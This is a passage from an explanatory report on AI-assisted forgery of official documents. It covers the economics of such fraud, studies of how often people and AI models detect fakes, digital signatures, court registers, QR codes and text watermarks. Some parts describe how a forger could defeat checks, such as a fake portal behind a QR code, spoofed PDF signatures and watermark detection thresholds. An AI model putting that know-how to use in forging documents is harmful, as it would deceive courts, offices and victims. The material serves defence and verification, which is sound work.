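p × G > c

where p is the chance that the recipient acts on it, G is what the forger then gains, and c is the cost of the attempt. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and each takes $200 worth of work, the forger needs to gain more than $10,000 from a success, which is about what the Ahmedabad company lost. If a model cuts the cost to $2, a gain of just over $100 is enough. Frauds against small firms and ordinary households, which used to be too much trouble, become worthwhile.

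Lower costs also let forgers make more attempts. If each office has a 2% chance of accepting a forgery and the offices decide independently, the chance that at least one of n offices accepts it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for a hundred offices. An office that catches 98% of forgeries may think its checks are good, even though a forger who tries a hundred such offices will probably succeed.

Both calculations assume that most of the effort in a fraud goes into the text, but in the known frauds it did not. The Ahmedabad group still had to hold the calls, visit the office and arrange bank accounts, and each new victim added to the risk of arrest. Forging many documents also makes detection more likely, because offices can warn one another and similar documents are easier to spot in bulk. There is little sign of bulk forgery so far. The police suspect that the Ahmedabad group had six victims,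 and the telecom department is known to have received two forged orders. A surge in volume is therefore still mostly a forecast, though a reasonable one.

Language models' fluency in many languages could matter more than cost. Clumsy wording used to give many forgeries away, particularly when the forger was writing in a foreign language. Current models write competent official prose in Hindi or Chinese as readily as in English, so the absence of mistakes is no longer much evidence that a document is genuine. This would help a fraudster abroad imitate a local court, though none of the cases here clearly involved a forger working from abroad. The men arrested in Ahmedabad all lived there, and nobody has identified who wrote the High Court orders.

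The clearest change is that people can now produce a convincing counterfeit without meaning to. Before language models, a person had to write a false notice themselves and usually knew what it was for. The Hangzhou resident was testing what a chatbot could do, and the users who got an apology from DeepSeek may have thought it was real. Criminal law can do little when nobody meant to deceive, so the people best placed to prevent the harm are the developer, who can affect how the chatbot's output looks, and the reader who is about to forward it.

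## How often people take such documents as authentic

Nobody knows how often people accept a counterfeit court order, gazette notice or government circular as real. No published experiment seems to have mixed genuine documents of these kinds with a language model's imitations and asked people to tell them apart. The closest evidence comes from experiments with receipts, loan documents, news texts and real government letters, and from archives that get requests for records that never existed.

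Some of these experiments have readers judge whether a machine wrote a text, others have them judge whether a document is genuine, and a few record whether readers act on it. The results can differ for the same document. A clerk may correctly guess that a chatbot drafted a ministry's circular, but the circular is still authentic if the ministry issued it. A driver may doubt that a letter about an unpaid toll is real and pay anyway, because the toll is small and the threatened penalty is large. The Indian telecom department blocked 129 websites because of two forged orders, apparently without anyone asking the courts whether the orders were genuine.

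### Whether a machine wrote it

Most of the research is about who or what produced a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy was usually close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above it. The texts included restaurant reviews, student essays, radiology reports and personal statements by medical school applicants, but no court orders or government notices.

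People had difficulty recognising machine-written text even before ChatGPT. In October 2019 Max Weiss had a program write and submit 1,001 comments to a US government website collecting views on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, health insurance for people on low incomes. The site accepted them, and they made up 55.3% of all comments submitted. He then withdrew them. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that 108 survey participants, who had first practised on easier examples, classified comments correctly 49.63% of the time. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than the models in common use today. The comments imitated citizens rather than an authority, so the result is weak evidence about official documents.

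Knowing whether a machine wrote an official document is little help in judging whether the document is authentic. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag an authentic circular that an official drafted with a chatbot and pass an order that a forger typed by hand.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked about source and authenticity separately. Participants on their website, JudgeGPT, read short news texts and rated them on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Machine-written and human-written texts got similar scores on both.

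This result is weaker than it sounds because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so probably only about 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper states that 1,054 participants each rated at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements. After about 30 texts, participants became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". If this finding holds up, it may matter more for offices, where a clerk may handle more than 30 documents in a morning.

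### Whether it is genuine

A checker's miss rate (the share of counterfeits accepted) means little without the false alarm rate (the share of genuine documents rejected), because rejecting every document gives a miss rate of zero.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 adults without special training could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each participant saw ten of each, showing the kinds of things people submit pictures of in small civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Participants could answer "unsure", and 64.8% of their definite answers were correct. They recognised 93.0% of the images from the easiest generator as AI-generated, but only 48.5% of those from the hardest, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

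People did worst on receipts and lists, the category closest to official documents. They accepted 29.1% of the synthetic items as real and rejected 51.3% of the real ones. With about 260 answers in this category, each figure could be off by seven to nine percentage points. People who rejected a real receipt often pointed to creases, warped paper or crooked text, all of which are normal in a photographed receipt. A genuine court order that has been stamped, folded and scanned may look fake for similar reasons.

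*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found lower error rates with receipts from an older image generator. Thirty people rated how realistic each receipt looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less counted as "fake". This gives a miss rate (counterfeits taken as genuine) of 23% and a false alarm rate (genuine receipts taken as fake) of 12%. If a score of 4 also counts as "fake", the miss rate falls to 7% but the false alarm rate rises to 31%. If only scores of 1 and 2 count, the rates are 52% and 6%. Making readers more suspicious probably has the same effect as raising the cut-off, so they miss fewer counterfeits but reject more genuine documents.

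Many of the AI-generated receipts also had arithmetic errors that people rarely notice by looking. The image generator imitated the look of a total without adding up the prices, so items that sum to $24.74 might have a subtotal of $24.99. A Claude Sonnet model that checked the arithmetic missed only 2.8% of the fakes. Such errors are of little use for detecting fake court orders, which seldom contain columns of figures.

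Newer forgeries are probably harder to spot. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which people correctly identified only 50.1% of receipts and business forms that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had altered.

AI models make different mistakes from people. The four that Tan and colleagues tested, which are now about a year old, accepted all 200 real photographs. But they accepted most of the images from the best generators too, and on average recognised only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as synthetic. Combining the models helped little because they tended to miss the same images. All four accepted the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, about four times the share expected if their errors had been independent. Three programs built to detect AI images did even worse, and *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that existing detectors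 are much less accurate on AI-generated documents than on other AI-generated pictures.

The table shows how much the two rates vary.

| Test | Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all images | 136 laypeople | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| Tan and colleagues, receipts and lists | The same people | 29.1% | 51.3% |
| Tan and colleagues, all images | Four AI models, average | 55.9% | 0% |
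| Zhang and colleagues, receipts | 30 people | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, receipts | Claude Sonnet | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, receipts | Grok 4 | 0.1% | 90.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, receipts | Llama 4 Scout | 88.6% | 1.7% |

Grok 4 caught almost every fake only because it labeled nearly every document as fake. An office that wants to use a model as a checker would first have to test it on the office's own documents, measuring both how often it catches fakes and how often it wrongly flags genuine documents.

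### What a verdict is worth

Suppose that 1 in 100 documents reaching an office is counterfeit, and that the staff make errors at the rates Tan and colleagues found for receipts. Out of 10,000 documents, the staff would reject 71 of the 100 counterfeits and 5,079 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Counterfeits would make up 1.4% of the 5,150 documents they call fake and 0.6% of the 4,850 they call real, so their verdict would barely change the initial 1% chance that a document is counterfeit.

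The general formula is

P(counterfeit, given a "fake" verdict) = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of documents that are counterfeit, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. In the experiment half the images were synthetic. With b at 50%, the same staff would be right 58% of the time when they said "fake", so people look much better at this in an experiment than they would in an office where counterfeits are rare. With the lower error rates from Zhang and colleagues and b at 1%, a "fake" verdict would be right about 6% of the time. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured what share of the official documents in circulation are counterfeit.

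A checker that never raised a false alarm would be far more useful, because every document it flagged would be counterfeit. The four AI models seem to come close, but raising no false alarms on 200 real images is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, and with their average miss rate, only about 23% of the documents they flagged would be counterfeit if 1% of all documents were. If forgers used the best generator, a model's acceptance of a document would lower the chance that it was counterfeit only from 1% to about 0.95%.

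Checking can be worthwhile even when counterfeits are rare. If acting on a counterfeit would cost $10,000, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $100, far more than the cost of a phone call to the court. But the check has to be more reliable than looking at the document.

### Readers without a warning

These error rates may not carry over to official documents. Till receipts don't come from a public authority, and participants in the study by Tan and colleagues saw only photographs that they could not enlarge. They also knew that some of the images might be AI-generated, whereas someone who gets a court order by e-mail usually has no such warning.

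A warning can make a large difference. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, people who knew they might be chatting with a machine judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know. The experiment had only 21 participants, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested whether experienced reviewers would notice altered documents. AI agents created three fictitious loan applicants from 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers by changing the names, addresses and account numbers but not the layout or the sums of money. Three freelancers who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's papers. They knew that the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files.

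The reviewers gave 132 verdicts, and 115 of them were "clear". Only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern caused by an actual change, and all 14 were about numbers that disagreed, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Nobody identified a change from how it looked. Some reviewers thought the backgrounds of certain statements looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same backgrounds.

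The reviewers noticed mismatches within a file more often than mismatches between files. They reported 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file in the same application. They raised no valid concern about the 31 files without any mismatch. The researchers knew about the mismatches and left them in, so a more careful forger would have given the reviewers even less to find. A counterfeit court order may contradict only the court's own files, which the reader doesn't have at hand.

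The study has serious limits. It had only three reviewers and no genuine files, so it could not measure a false alarm rate. Each reviewer got $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files. A real lender might also call the employer or the bank. The researchers work for Scam.ai, which develops products that detect document fraud, and the lead researcher also worked on the receipt study by Zhang and colleagues. Even so, readers who aren't warned about fakes probably miss more of them than readers who are, so the 29.1% miss rate for receipts is likely too low for unwarned readers.

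### Why official form persuades

Experiments with real government letters show that people are more likely to do what a letter asks if it looks formal. *The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) reports three trials in which US authorities randomly assigned people to receive either a formal or an informal letter.

In the first trial, a city asked 10,000 businesses to register as local, women-owned or minority-owned. Businesses that received a formal black-and-white letter beginning "Dear Business Owner" were 25% more likely to register than those that got a friendlier letter in colour, though the friendlier one was half as long and easier to read. In another city, a formal letter led to 45% more enrolments in a scheme that covers ambulance rides than a flyer with pictures did. In California both versions had the same words, but the formal layout raised the share of people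 who visited a website from 2.8% to 3.6%. The gains were small in absolute terms, at most 1.9 percentage points, but more than 84% of the experts surveyed had expected the informal version to do better each time.

In follow-up surveys, people considered the sender of a formal letter more competent and trustworthy, and the request more important, although they did not understand it any better. Judging a letter by its formality is a sensible shortcut for someone who has never dealt with the office and has little other evidence. People expect governments to write formally, and every letter in these trials was genuine.

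*Deceit and Deception*, an older study of phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender), found that design features meant to look authentic increased trust in both genuine and forged messages. Language models can supply formal wording, but layout also matters. In an online experiment by Linos and colleagues, a formal layout did more than formal wording to make a letter seem formal, and the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A model's text therefore becomes more persuasive when someone pastes it under a copied letterhead.

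Urgency and rank probably make people less likely to check. A deadline makes the delay of a phone call seem risky, and a junior clerk may find it awkward to ask whether a judge's order is real. People in the surveys by Linos and colleagues thought it more important to answer a request from the government than the same request from a company or charity. But none of the experiments described here measured whether rank or a deadline stops people from checking.

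*Expenses fraud*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, quotes an expert who says that checkers need "time to stand back and stress test" what they are about to approve. In the test by Tan and colleagues, however, slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were 72.0% correct, while the slowest fifth, with a median of two minutes, were 60.6% correct. Harder images probably took longer, but the extra time did not make up for the difficulty. An office would gain more by using those two minutes to contact the issuing authority.

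Another expert in the ICAEW article had yet to see a truly convincing AI-generated receipt. This is weak evidence, because people who are fooled by a fake don't know they have seen one.

### Requests for records that never existed

Some people ask archives and libraries for records that a chatbot invented. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives many historians use, published an *Important notice* warning that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists.

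The Library of Virginia told Vergano it estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by e-mail. Some of these questions cite published works or unique documents that do not exist. The 15% also includes questions whose references are real, so the share with invented references must be lower.

Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, said it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book should appear in several catalogues, so its absence from all of them is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, but a letter may exist only in one box that nobody has fully catalogued. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and say whether AI supplied them, and will probably limit staff time on verification.

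Such requests don't measure how often people fail to spot an invented reference, because those who write to an archive may already have doubts, and those who trusted the reference and never asked aren't counted. The requests do show that many people find these references plausible enough to spend their own time and an archivist's time on them.

AI models can decline to answer, and some often do, so the ICRC goes too far in saying that AI tools always produce an answer. More importantly, the ICRC also says in its notice that failure to find a document does not mean the organisation is withholding it. The reference may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made it up. A researcher who trusts the chatbot more than the archivist could easily suspect a cover-up.

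An agency asked for an embarrassing document could also falsely deny that it exists by saying the reference looks like something an AI made up. A complete public catalogue would let researchers check such a denial, and it would also protect archives from being falsely accused of hiding records.

### Genuine documents dismissed as fake

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get from public awareness of fakes. Once people know that anyone can produce a convincing forgery, liars can more easily deny a genuine document. The high false alarm rates suggest that such denials could work, since participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected more than a third of the real photographs even though no one had argued that they were fake. The researchers warn that parties to a lawsuit will increasingly be able to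 exploit such doubts.

There is also evidence against a large dividend. *Cryptographic Deniability* describes a survey of 1,200 people about encrypted messages in a courtroom setting. The supposed author's denial of having written a message was not effective without supporting evidence. The two results are compatible because someone judging an isolated photograph in a test has no context and loses nothing by calling it fake, while someone judging a denial in court knows that the person has a reason to lie.

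Neither study used official documents, for which a false denial should usually be easier to expose. If a landlord claims that a court order against him is fake, the tenant can ask the court whether it issued the order. The liar's dividend is larger when the authority itself issues the denial. A ministry could dismiss a leaked circular as AI-generated, and the best proof that it was genuine would be in the ministry's own files.

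People can also mistake genuine documents for fakes when no one is lying to them. A tenant who takes a real eviction notice for a scam may miss the hearing and lose her home. General warnings about AI forgeries are likely to make such mistakes more common, because they increase suspicion without giving people a better way to tell real documents from fake ones. In the example with 10,000 documents, the staff wrongly rejected about 72 genuine ones for each counterfeit they caught. A better warning would tell people to contact the court before they obey or ignore an order, and to look up the court's phone number themselves instead of using the one on the document.

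## How an authority can prove that a document is genuine

Calling the court works for a tenant with one order, but it is slow for an office that handles hundreds, and someone at the court has to answer. An issuing authority can make checking easier by supplying provenance, which is checkable information about where a document came from and what happened to it afterwards. The authority can attach a digital signature, so that the proof stays with the file, or keep a register that readers can consult themselves, and many authorities do both.

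### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a code, computed with a secret key, that lets anyone confirm who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It is different from a picture of a handwritten signature, which anyone can copy from one document to another.

The signer's software first computes a hash, a short code that depends on every character in the file. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any length. The code begins 6b86b273 for a file that contains only the digit 1, and d4735e3a for a file that contains only the digit 2. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

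The software then signs the hash. The court has two linked keys, one that it keeps secret and one that it publishes. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how they work. Suppose an order tells a company to pay 5,000 rupees, and the toy hash is the remainder after dividing that sum by 33, which is 17. The court's secret key is 7, so its software raises 17 to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33 (written "mod 33"):

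signature = 17⁷ mod 33 = 8

The public key is 3, together with the number 33. Anyone can use it to recover the hash from the signature:

8³ mod 33 = 512 mod 33 = 17

The reader's software also computes the hash of the order it received and compares the two. If somebody has changed the 5 to a 9, the hashes will not match.

| Order received | Its hash | Signature | Hash recovered from the signature | Result |
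|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5,000 rupees | 17 | 8 | 17 | Valid |
| Pay 9,000 rupees | 24 | 8 | 17 | Invalid |

To fix this, the forger would need a signature that gives 24, which can only be computed with the secret key. In the toy version, anyone can work out the secret key because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. A real RSA key typically uses a number of more than 600 digits, and no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The toy hash is also too weak, because an order to pay 5,033 rupees leaves the same remainder, so the court's signature would be valid for that order too.

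The reader still needs to know whose key it is. A forger can generate a pair of keys and name them "Allahabad High Court", so a certificate authority checks the court's identity and signs a certificate that links the court's name to its public key. The reader's software comes with a list of certificate authorities that it accepts. A valid result therefore means that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, and that an accepted authority had linked the key to the name on the certificate. The reader has to check that name, because a counterfeit order can carry a valid signature from somebody who is not a court.

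A valid signature is not evidence that a document's contents are true. The Indian customs order that cited nonexistent judgments would have passed every verification step if the official had signed it digitally, because it was that official's order.

### Signed gazettes and electronic seals

The US Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal documents, has digitally signed PDF files since 2008, including issues of the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily gazette. Each signed file has an eagle and the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information", and Adobe's PDF reader shows whether the signature is valid. The eagle alone doesn't prove that a file is genuine, since a forger can paste it onto any page. The office signs the file, rather than the agency that wrote the notice, so readers rely on the office to have received the right text.

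The European Union has made the electronic edition of its *Official Journal*, where EU laws appear, the legal original. Until 1 July 2013, only the printed edition was authentic in law. Regulation 216/2013 then transferred that status to the electronic edition, which carries a signature or seal. A printed edition now has legal force only if a breakdown prevents electronic publication. A page printed from the website is what Duranti would call a simple copy.

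Another EU law, the eIDAS regulation of 2014, distinguishes electronic signatures, which belong to people, from electronic seals, which belong to organisations. A ministry can keep using its seal when officials leave. The strongest kind, a "qualified" seal, requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a secure device to create it. Courts throughout the EU must presume that a file with a qualified seal is intact and comes from the organisation named, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence. The presumption doesn't cover whether the file's contents are true. Each member state publishes a list of its qualified providers, so an office in Portugal can check a seal from an Estonian ministry it has never dealt with.

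Some Indian courts already use similar technology. A Delhi High Court order in a case about deepfakes is digitally signed, according to its footer, which includes a QR code for checking the order on the court's portal.

### What Content Credentials assert

Many people see official notices only as photographs or videos. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to such files. These histories are known publicly as Content Credentials, and some AI companies also attach them to their models' output.

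A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes statements about what it did, such as taking a picture at a certain time or cropping it. It computes hashes of the statements and the picture and signs them together. The next program can add its own signed statements that refer to the earlier ones. A reader might learn that a ministry's press office exported a photograph at ten o'clock and that a newspaper cropped it at eleven.

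The credentials show only that a particular signer made certain statements about a file and that nobody has altered those statements since. The standard expressly leaves open whether the statements are true. If a fraudster photographs a counterfeit court order with a camera that signs its pictures, the credentials will correctly record that the camera took the picture, but they won't show whether a court issued the order. A reader who wants to know whether a ministry issued a notice needs credentials that the ministry itself signed.

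A signed history can also be false. In September 2025 the camera maker Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, which it could do because somebody had reported the fault. Until then, the false history would have passed as valid.

### Looking the document up

To use a register, the reader finds the court's website without relying on the document, enters the case number and compares the order there with the copy. This works even for a paper copy or a blurred screenshot, as long as the number is legible. A register can also show that a judge has since withdrawn the order, whereas a digital signature remains valid after the order is withdrawn. But a reader can verify a signed file without connecting to the court, and the software will catch a changed digit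 that a person comparing two long orders might miss.

An order's absence from the register is strong evidence of a counterfeit only when the register is nearly complete. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 documents are counterfeit, and that the register contains 95% of the genuine ones. A search will find none of the 100 counterfeits, but it will also miss 495 genuine documents, so only 17% of the missing documents are counterfeit. If the register contains 99.9% of the genuine ones, the figure is 91%. A court therefore does more against forgery by entering its orders promptly than by improving its seal.

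India's Directorate of Enforcement, which investigates money laundering, keeps a register that recipients can use to check whether a summons is genuine. The Directorate of Enforcement (2025) warned that swindlers had been sending fake summonses that recipients found hard to tell from real ones. Each summons from the agency's computer system has a QR code and a unique passcode. According to LiveLaw's *ED Warns Against Fake Summons & 'Digital Arrest' Scams*, a recipient who doesn't scan the code can enter the summons number and passcode on the agency's website. The site shows who received the summons, the issuing officer's rank and the date. Because the search requires a passcode, strangers can't browse the register to find out who is under investigation.

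The recipient has to wait 24 hours from the date of issue, not counting weekends and holidays, before checking a summons in the register, so someone who gets one on a Friday may be unable to check it until Monday. The Directorate of Enforcement's *Procedure for verification of summons* also lets officers issue summonses outside the system in "certain exceptional circumstances". A genuine summons of that kind would fail the check, and a fraudster can claim that a fake summons is one of these exceptions.

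### The QR code on the forged order

A QR code is a pattern of squares that usually contains a web address. Whoever makes the document chooses the address. The code on the forged Allahabad order led to a page that showed only the case number, and Daily Pioneer reports that the e-mail to the telecom department gave the same number. An official who scanned the code would therefore have seen the same number in three places. The match was not evidence that the order was genuine, because one forger had presumably supplied the number in all three.

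A check is useful only if a counterfeit would probably fail it. Anyone who can forge an order can also make a web page that matches it, so following the document's own link doesn't show that the order is genuine. A more careful forger than this one could have copied the design of the court's portal, registered a similar web address and displayed the whole order with a green tick. The phone number and e-mail address on a document are unreliable for the same reason.

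Genuine QR codes are still convenient for readers who check that the address belongs to the court before they trust the page. Readers should also compare the details on the page with those in the document, since a forger can copy a code from a genuine order and send them to the court's real page about a different case. Readers who type in the court's known address don't have to judge whether a link is real.

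An authority can also put signed data in the code instead of a link. The EU did this in 2021 with its COVID certificates. The code contained the holder's details and a digital signature, and the checking app already had the issuers' public keys, so a forger could not use a link to send the checker to a fake website. Such a code still works after printing. It can hold only about 3,000 characters, which is enough for an order's number, date and main terms but often not for its full text. In October 2021, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated and the apps accepted them. The cause was apparently misuse of the issuing software, not a flaw in the signatures.

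### India's proposal in December 2026

India has decided it needs a way to verify official documents. Business Standard's *Centre weighs checks on court orders after forgeries trigger website blocks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 2 December, describes the minutes of a meeting on 16 November. At the meeting, a government panel asked the IT ministry to find out how people produce and spread forged orders and to propose remedies. The panel wanted "a reliable mechanism to authenticate notices, summons, orders and other official communications". The telecom ministry is separately reviewing its own procedures and considering extra checks. Neither plan has a published design or deadline.

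The panel mainly deals with a different fraud, "digital arrest", in which callers pose as police officers or judges and use forged papers to frighten people into paying. In October 2025 the Supreme Court of India (2025) called for coordinated national action against these schemes and the forgery of judicial documents they rely on. The home ministry later set up a committee on the schemes, and ThePrint reports that its members include officials from the IT ministry, the central bank and the telecom department. This is probably the same panel, and if so, the department that acted on the forged orders will help choose the remedy.

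The panel's wording covers more than court orders, which is sensible because the forged notices that X received named the Delhi Police. But a public register could not cover everything, because Indian ministries, police and courts issue tens of thousands of orders a year to restrict online content, and Business Standard describes these orders as largely confidential. An internet provider needs to confirm that such an order exists without making it public. A passcode like the Directorate of Enforcement's would allow this, as would a private system open only to the offices and companies that must carry out the orders.

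### Where signatures and registers fail

A digital signature is tied to the data in a file, so it is lost when someone prints the file, takes a screenshot or pastes the text into a chat. Most people see genuine notices in these forms too, so they can infer little from a missing signature. The Hangzhou driving notice spread as a screenshot, and a real notice from the city would probably have reached the same readers the same way.

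Software can also report a false result. In 2019 Vladislav Mladenov, Christian Mainka and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum showed that they could change what readers saw in a signed PDF without the program reporting a problem. They succeeded with 21 of the 22 desktop PDF viewers they tested. They exploited the way the programs decided which parts of a file the signature covered, without breaking the mathematics behind it. The makers of the main programs released fixes, but an office with old software may still be exposed.

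A thief who steals a court's secret key can sign anything in the court's name. The certificate authority can revoke the court's certificate only after somebody notices the theft, and revocation protects only readers whose software checks for it. Attackers also target certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar, had to replace its own certificates.

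On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public and have not named the methods affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that was briefed on the findings. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Most digital signatures on documents use one or the other, so their keys may be at risk.

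If Prince is right and the weaknesses extend to signatures, a forger might eventually be able to sign as a court without stealing its key. Old documents would also become harder to trust, because a forger could sign an order today and date it 2019. An archive can protect its signed files by adding a dated signature made with a newer method before the old one fails. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods, including ones for signatures, meant to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be able to replace any one method quickly. A court buying a signing system now should require one that allows such replacement.

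Registers are less exposed to this problem, although the connection to a court's website relies on the same cryptography. Their main weakness is coverage. Many older records exist only in ledgers or paper files, and poorer courts and land offices may have nothing online. Somebody with a deed from 1950 may have to travel to the office and wait for a clerk to find the record. If a court has sealed an order, closing the file to the public, an honest recipient will find nothing in the public register. The clerk could offer a service that takes the hash of the recipient's file and reports only whether it matches a sealed order. This would reveal almost nothing to outsiders, but it requires the exact file and would not work with a scan.

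The recipient may also never check. The Directorate of Enforcement (2021) announced the QR codes and passcodes four years before it repeated its warning about false summonses. ThePrint reports that a 76-year-old widow in Delhi allegedly lost 16.4 million rupees to people who threatened her with fake documents. A person in her position may be too frightened to look anything up, and the callers benefit from keeping her on the phone. In this type of fraud, a register helps a bank more than the victim, because a clerk can ask to see the order and check it before making a large transfer.

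### Checking before acting

The telecom department could have detected both forged orders by checking the courts' existing online records. It had no rule requiring a named official to find an order in the court's records, or confirm it with the registrar at an address the department already held, before anyone sent an instruction to internet providers. A signed PDF would not have helped an office that didn't check signatures.

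Such a rule would also protect officials. A clerk who delays a court order on his own initiative may worry about being held in contempt, and a published procedure would give him something to cite in his defense. The courts could remove any doubt by declaring that a short, documented delay for verification is not disobedience. They could also send orders directly to the department, which would then have no reason to act on an e-mail from a stranger.

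The work would be manageable. If India issues 30,000 restriction orders a year and each check takes ten minutes, the checks would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs spread over many offices. Telephoning overworked registries would take much longer, so the rule depends on technology to make the checks fast.

Delay is the more serious drawback. In July 2021, prisoners in Agra, India, stayed in jail for days after the Supreme Court had granted them bail, because the jail was waiting for certified copies of the order. The jail's caution was reasonable, since a forged release order could free a dangerous person. The court responded with FASTER, a system launched in 2022 that reduced the delay by sending authenticated orders electronically to the officials who must carry them out.

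A simple comparison helps to decide when a check is worth the wait. Ignoring staff time, and assuming that the check catches every counterfeit, it pays if

b × L > (1 − b) × d

where b is again the share of documents that are counterfeit, L is the loss from acting on one, and d is the harm from delaying a genuine one. With b at 1% and L at $10,000, checking pays if the delay does about $101 of harm or less. If only one document in 1,000 is counterfeit, the limit falls to about $10. A lookup that takes a minute will usually pass this test, and a three-day wait for a letter often won't. An office that has seen few forgeries should not conclude from this that its checks are unnecessary, because forgers may be avoiding it for that very reason.

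Averages are a poor guide when an order protects somebody from a violent partner, because even an hour may matter. The police can protect the victim at once and check the order meanwhile, since they can end the protection if the order proves false. A bank can likewise freeze a payment for a few hours before releasing the money. But a company that receives an emergency request for a customer's address should first telephone the police force on a number it already has, because it cannot take the information back once disclosed.

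An order to block a website usually leaves more time for checking. In November 2024 the Department of Telecommunications told providers to take "immediate necessary action" on two orders from a Delhi district court. The later order was two weeks old when the department sent its letter, so a ten-minute search of the court's records would barely have delayed the block.

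## Watermarks and labels on model output

A court can sign its orders to show that they are authentic. The maker of a language model can't do this for the court, but it can mark the model's output with a watermark or a label. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can recognise later. A label is a notice, visible or in the file's metadata, that AI made the content or that it is not an official record. Most of these marks indicate how a text was written, not whether a court issued it.

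### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that many later watermarks build on. Before picking each token, the program generating the text combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number, and uses that number to split the model's vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, and picks as usual. Because the split changes with the previous token, a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", and readers don't notice the watermark.

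Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "end" and "cease" fit a sentence equally well and only "end" is green, the program will pick "end" 88% of the time instead of 50%. Adding δ has almost no effect after "IT IS HEREBY". If "ORDERED" has a probability of 99.9% and is red while every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%.

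The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text and g is the share of green tokens expected in unmarked writing. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

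Suppose half the vocabulary is green, each word is one token, and 60% of the words in a text are green. A 200-word text then has 120 green words, 20 more than the 100 expected by chance, so z is 20 ÷ 7.07, or 2.8, and the detector does not flag it. An 800-word text has 480 green words, 80 more than expected, so z is 80 ÷ 14.14, or 5.7, and the detector flags it. At this share of green words, a text needs 400 words to reach the threshold of z = 4.

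An office could lower the threshold to 2.8 and catch the shorter text, but it would then wrongly flag about one in 400 unmarked texts.

Watermarked ordinary prose usually has more than 60% green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model from 2022 continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With δ at 2, about 80% of the tokens were green on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. With δ at 1, it caught only 76.7%. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but pushes the model towards words that fit less well.

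### Google's SynthID-Text

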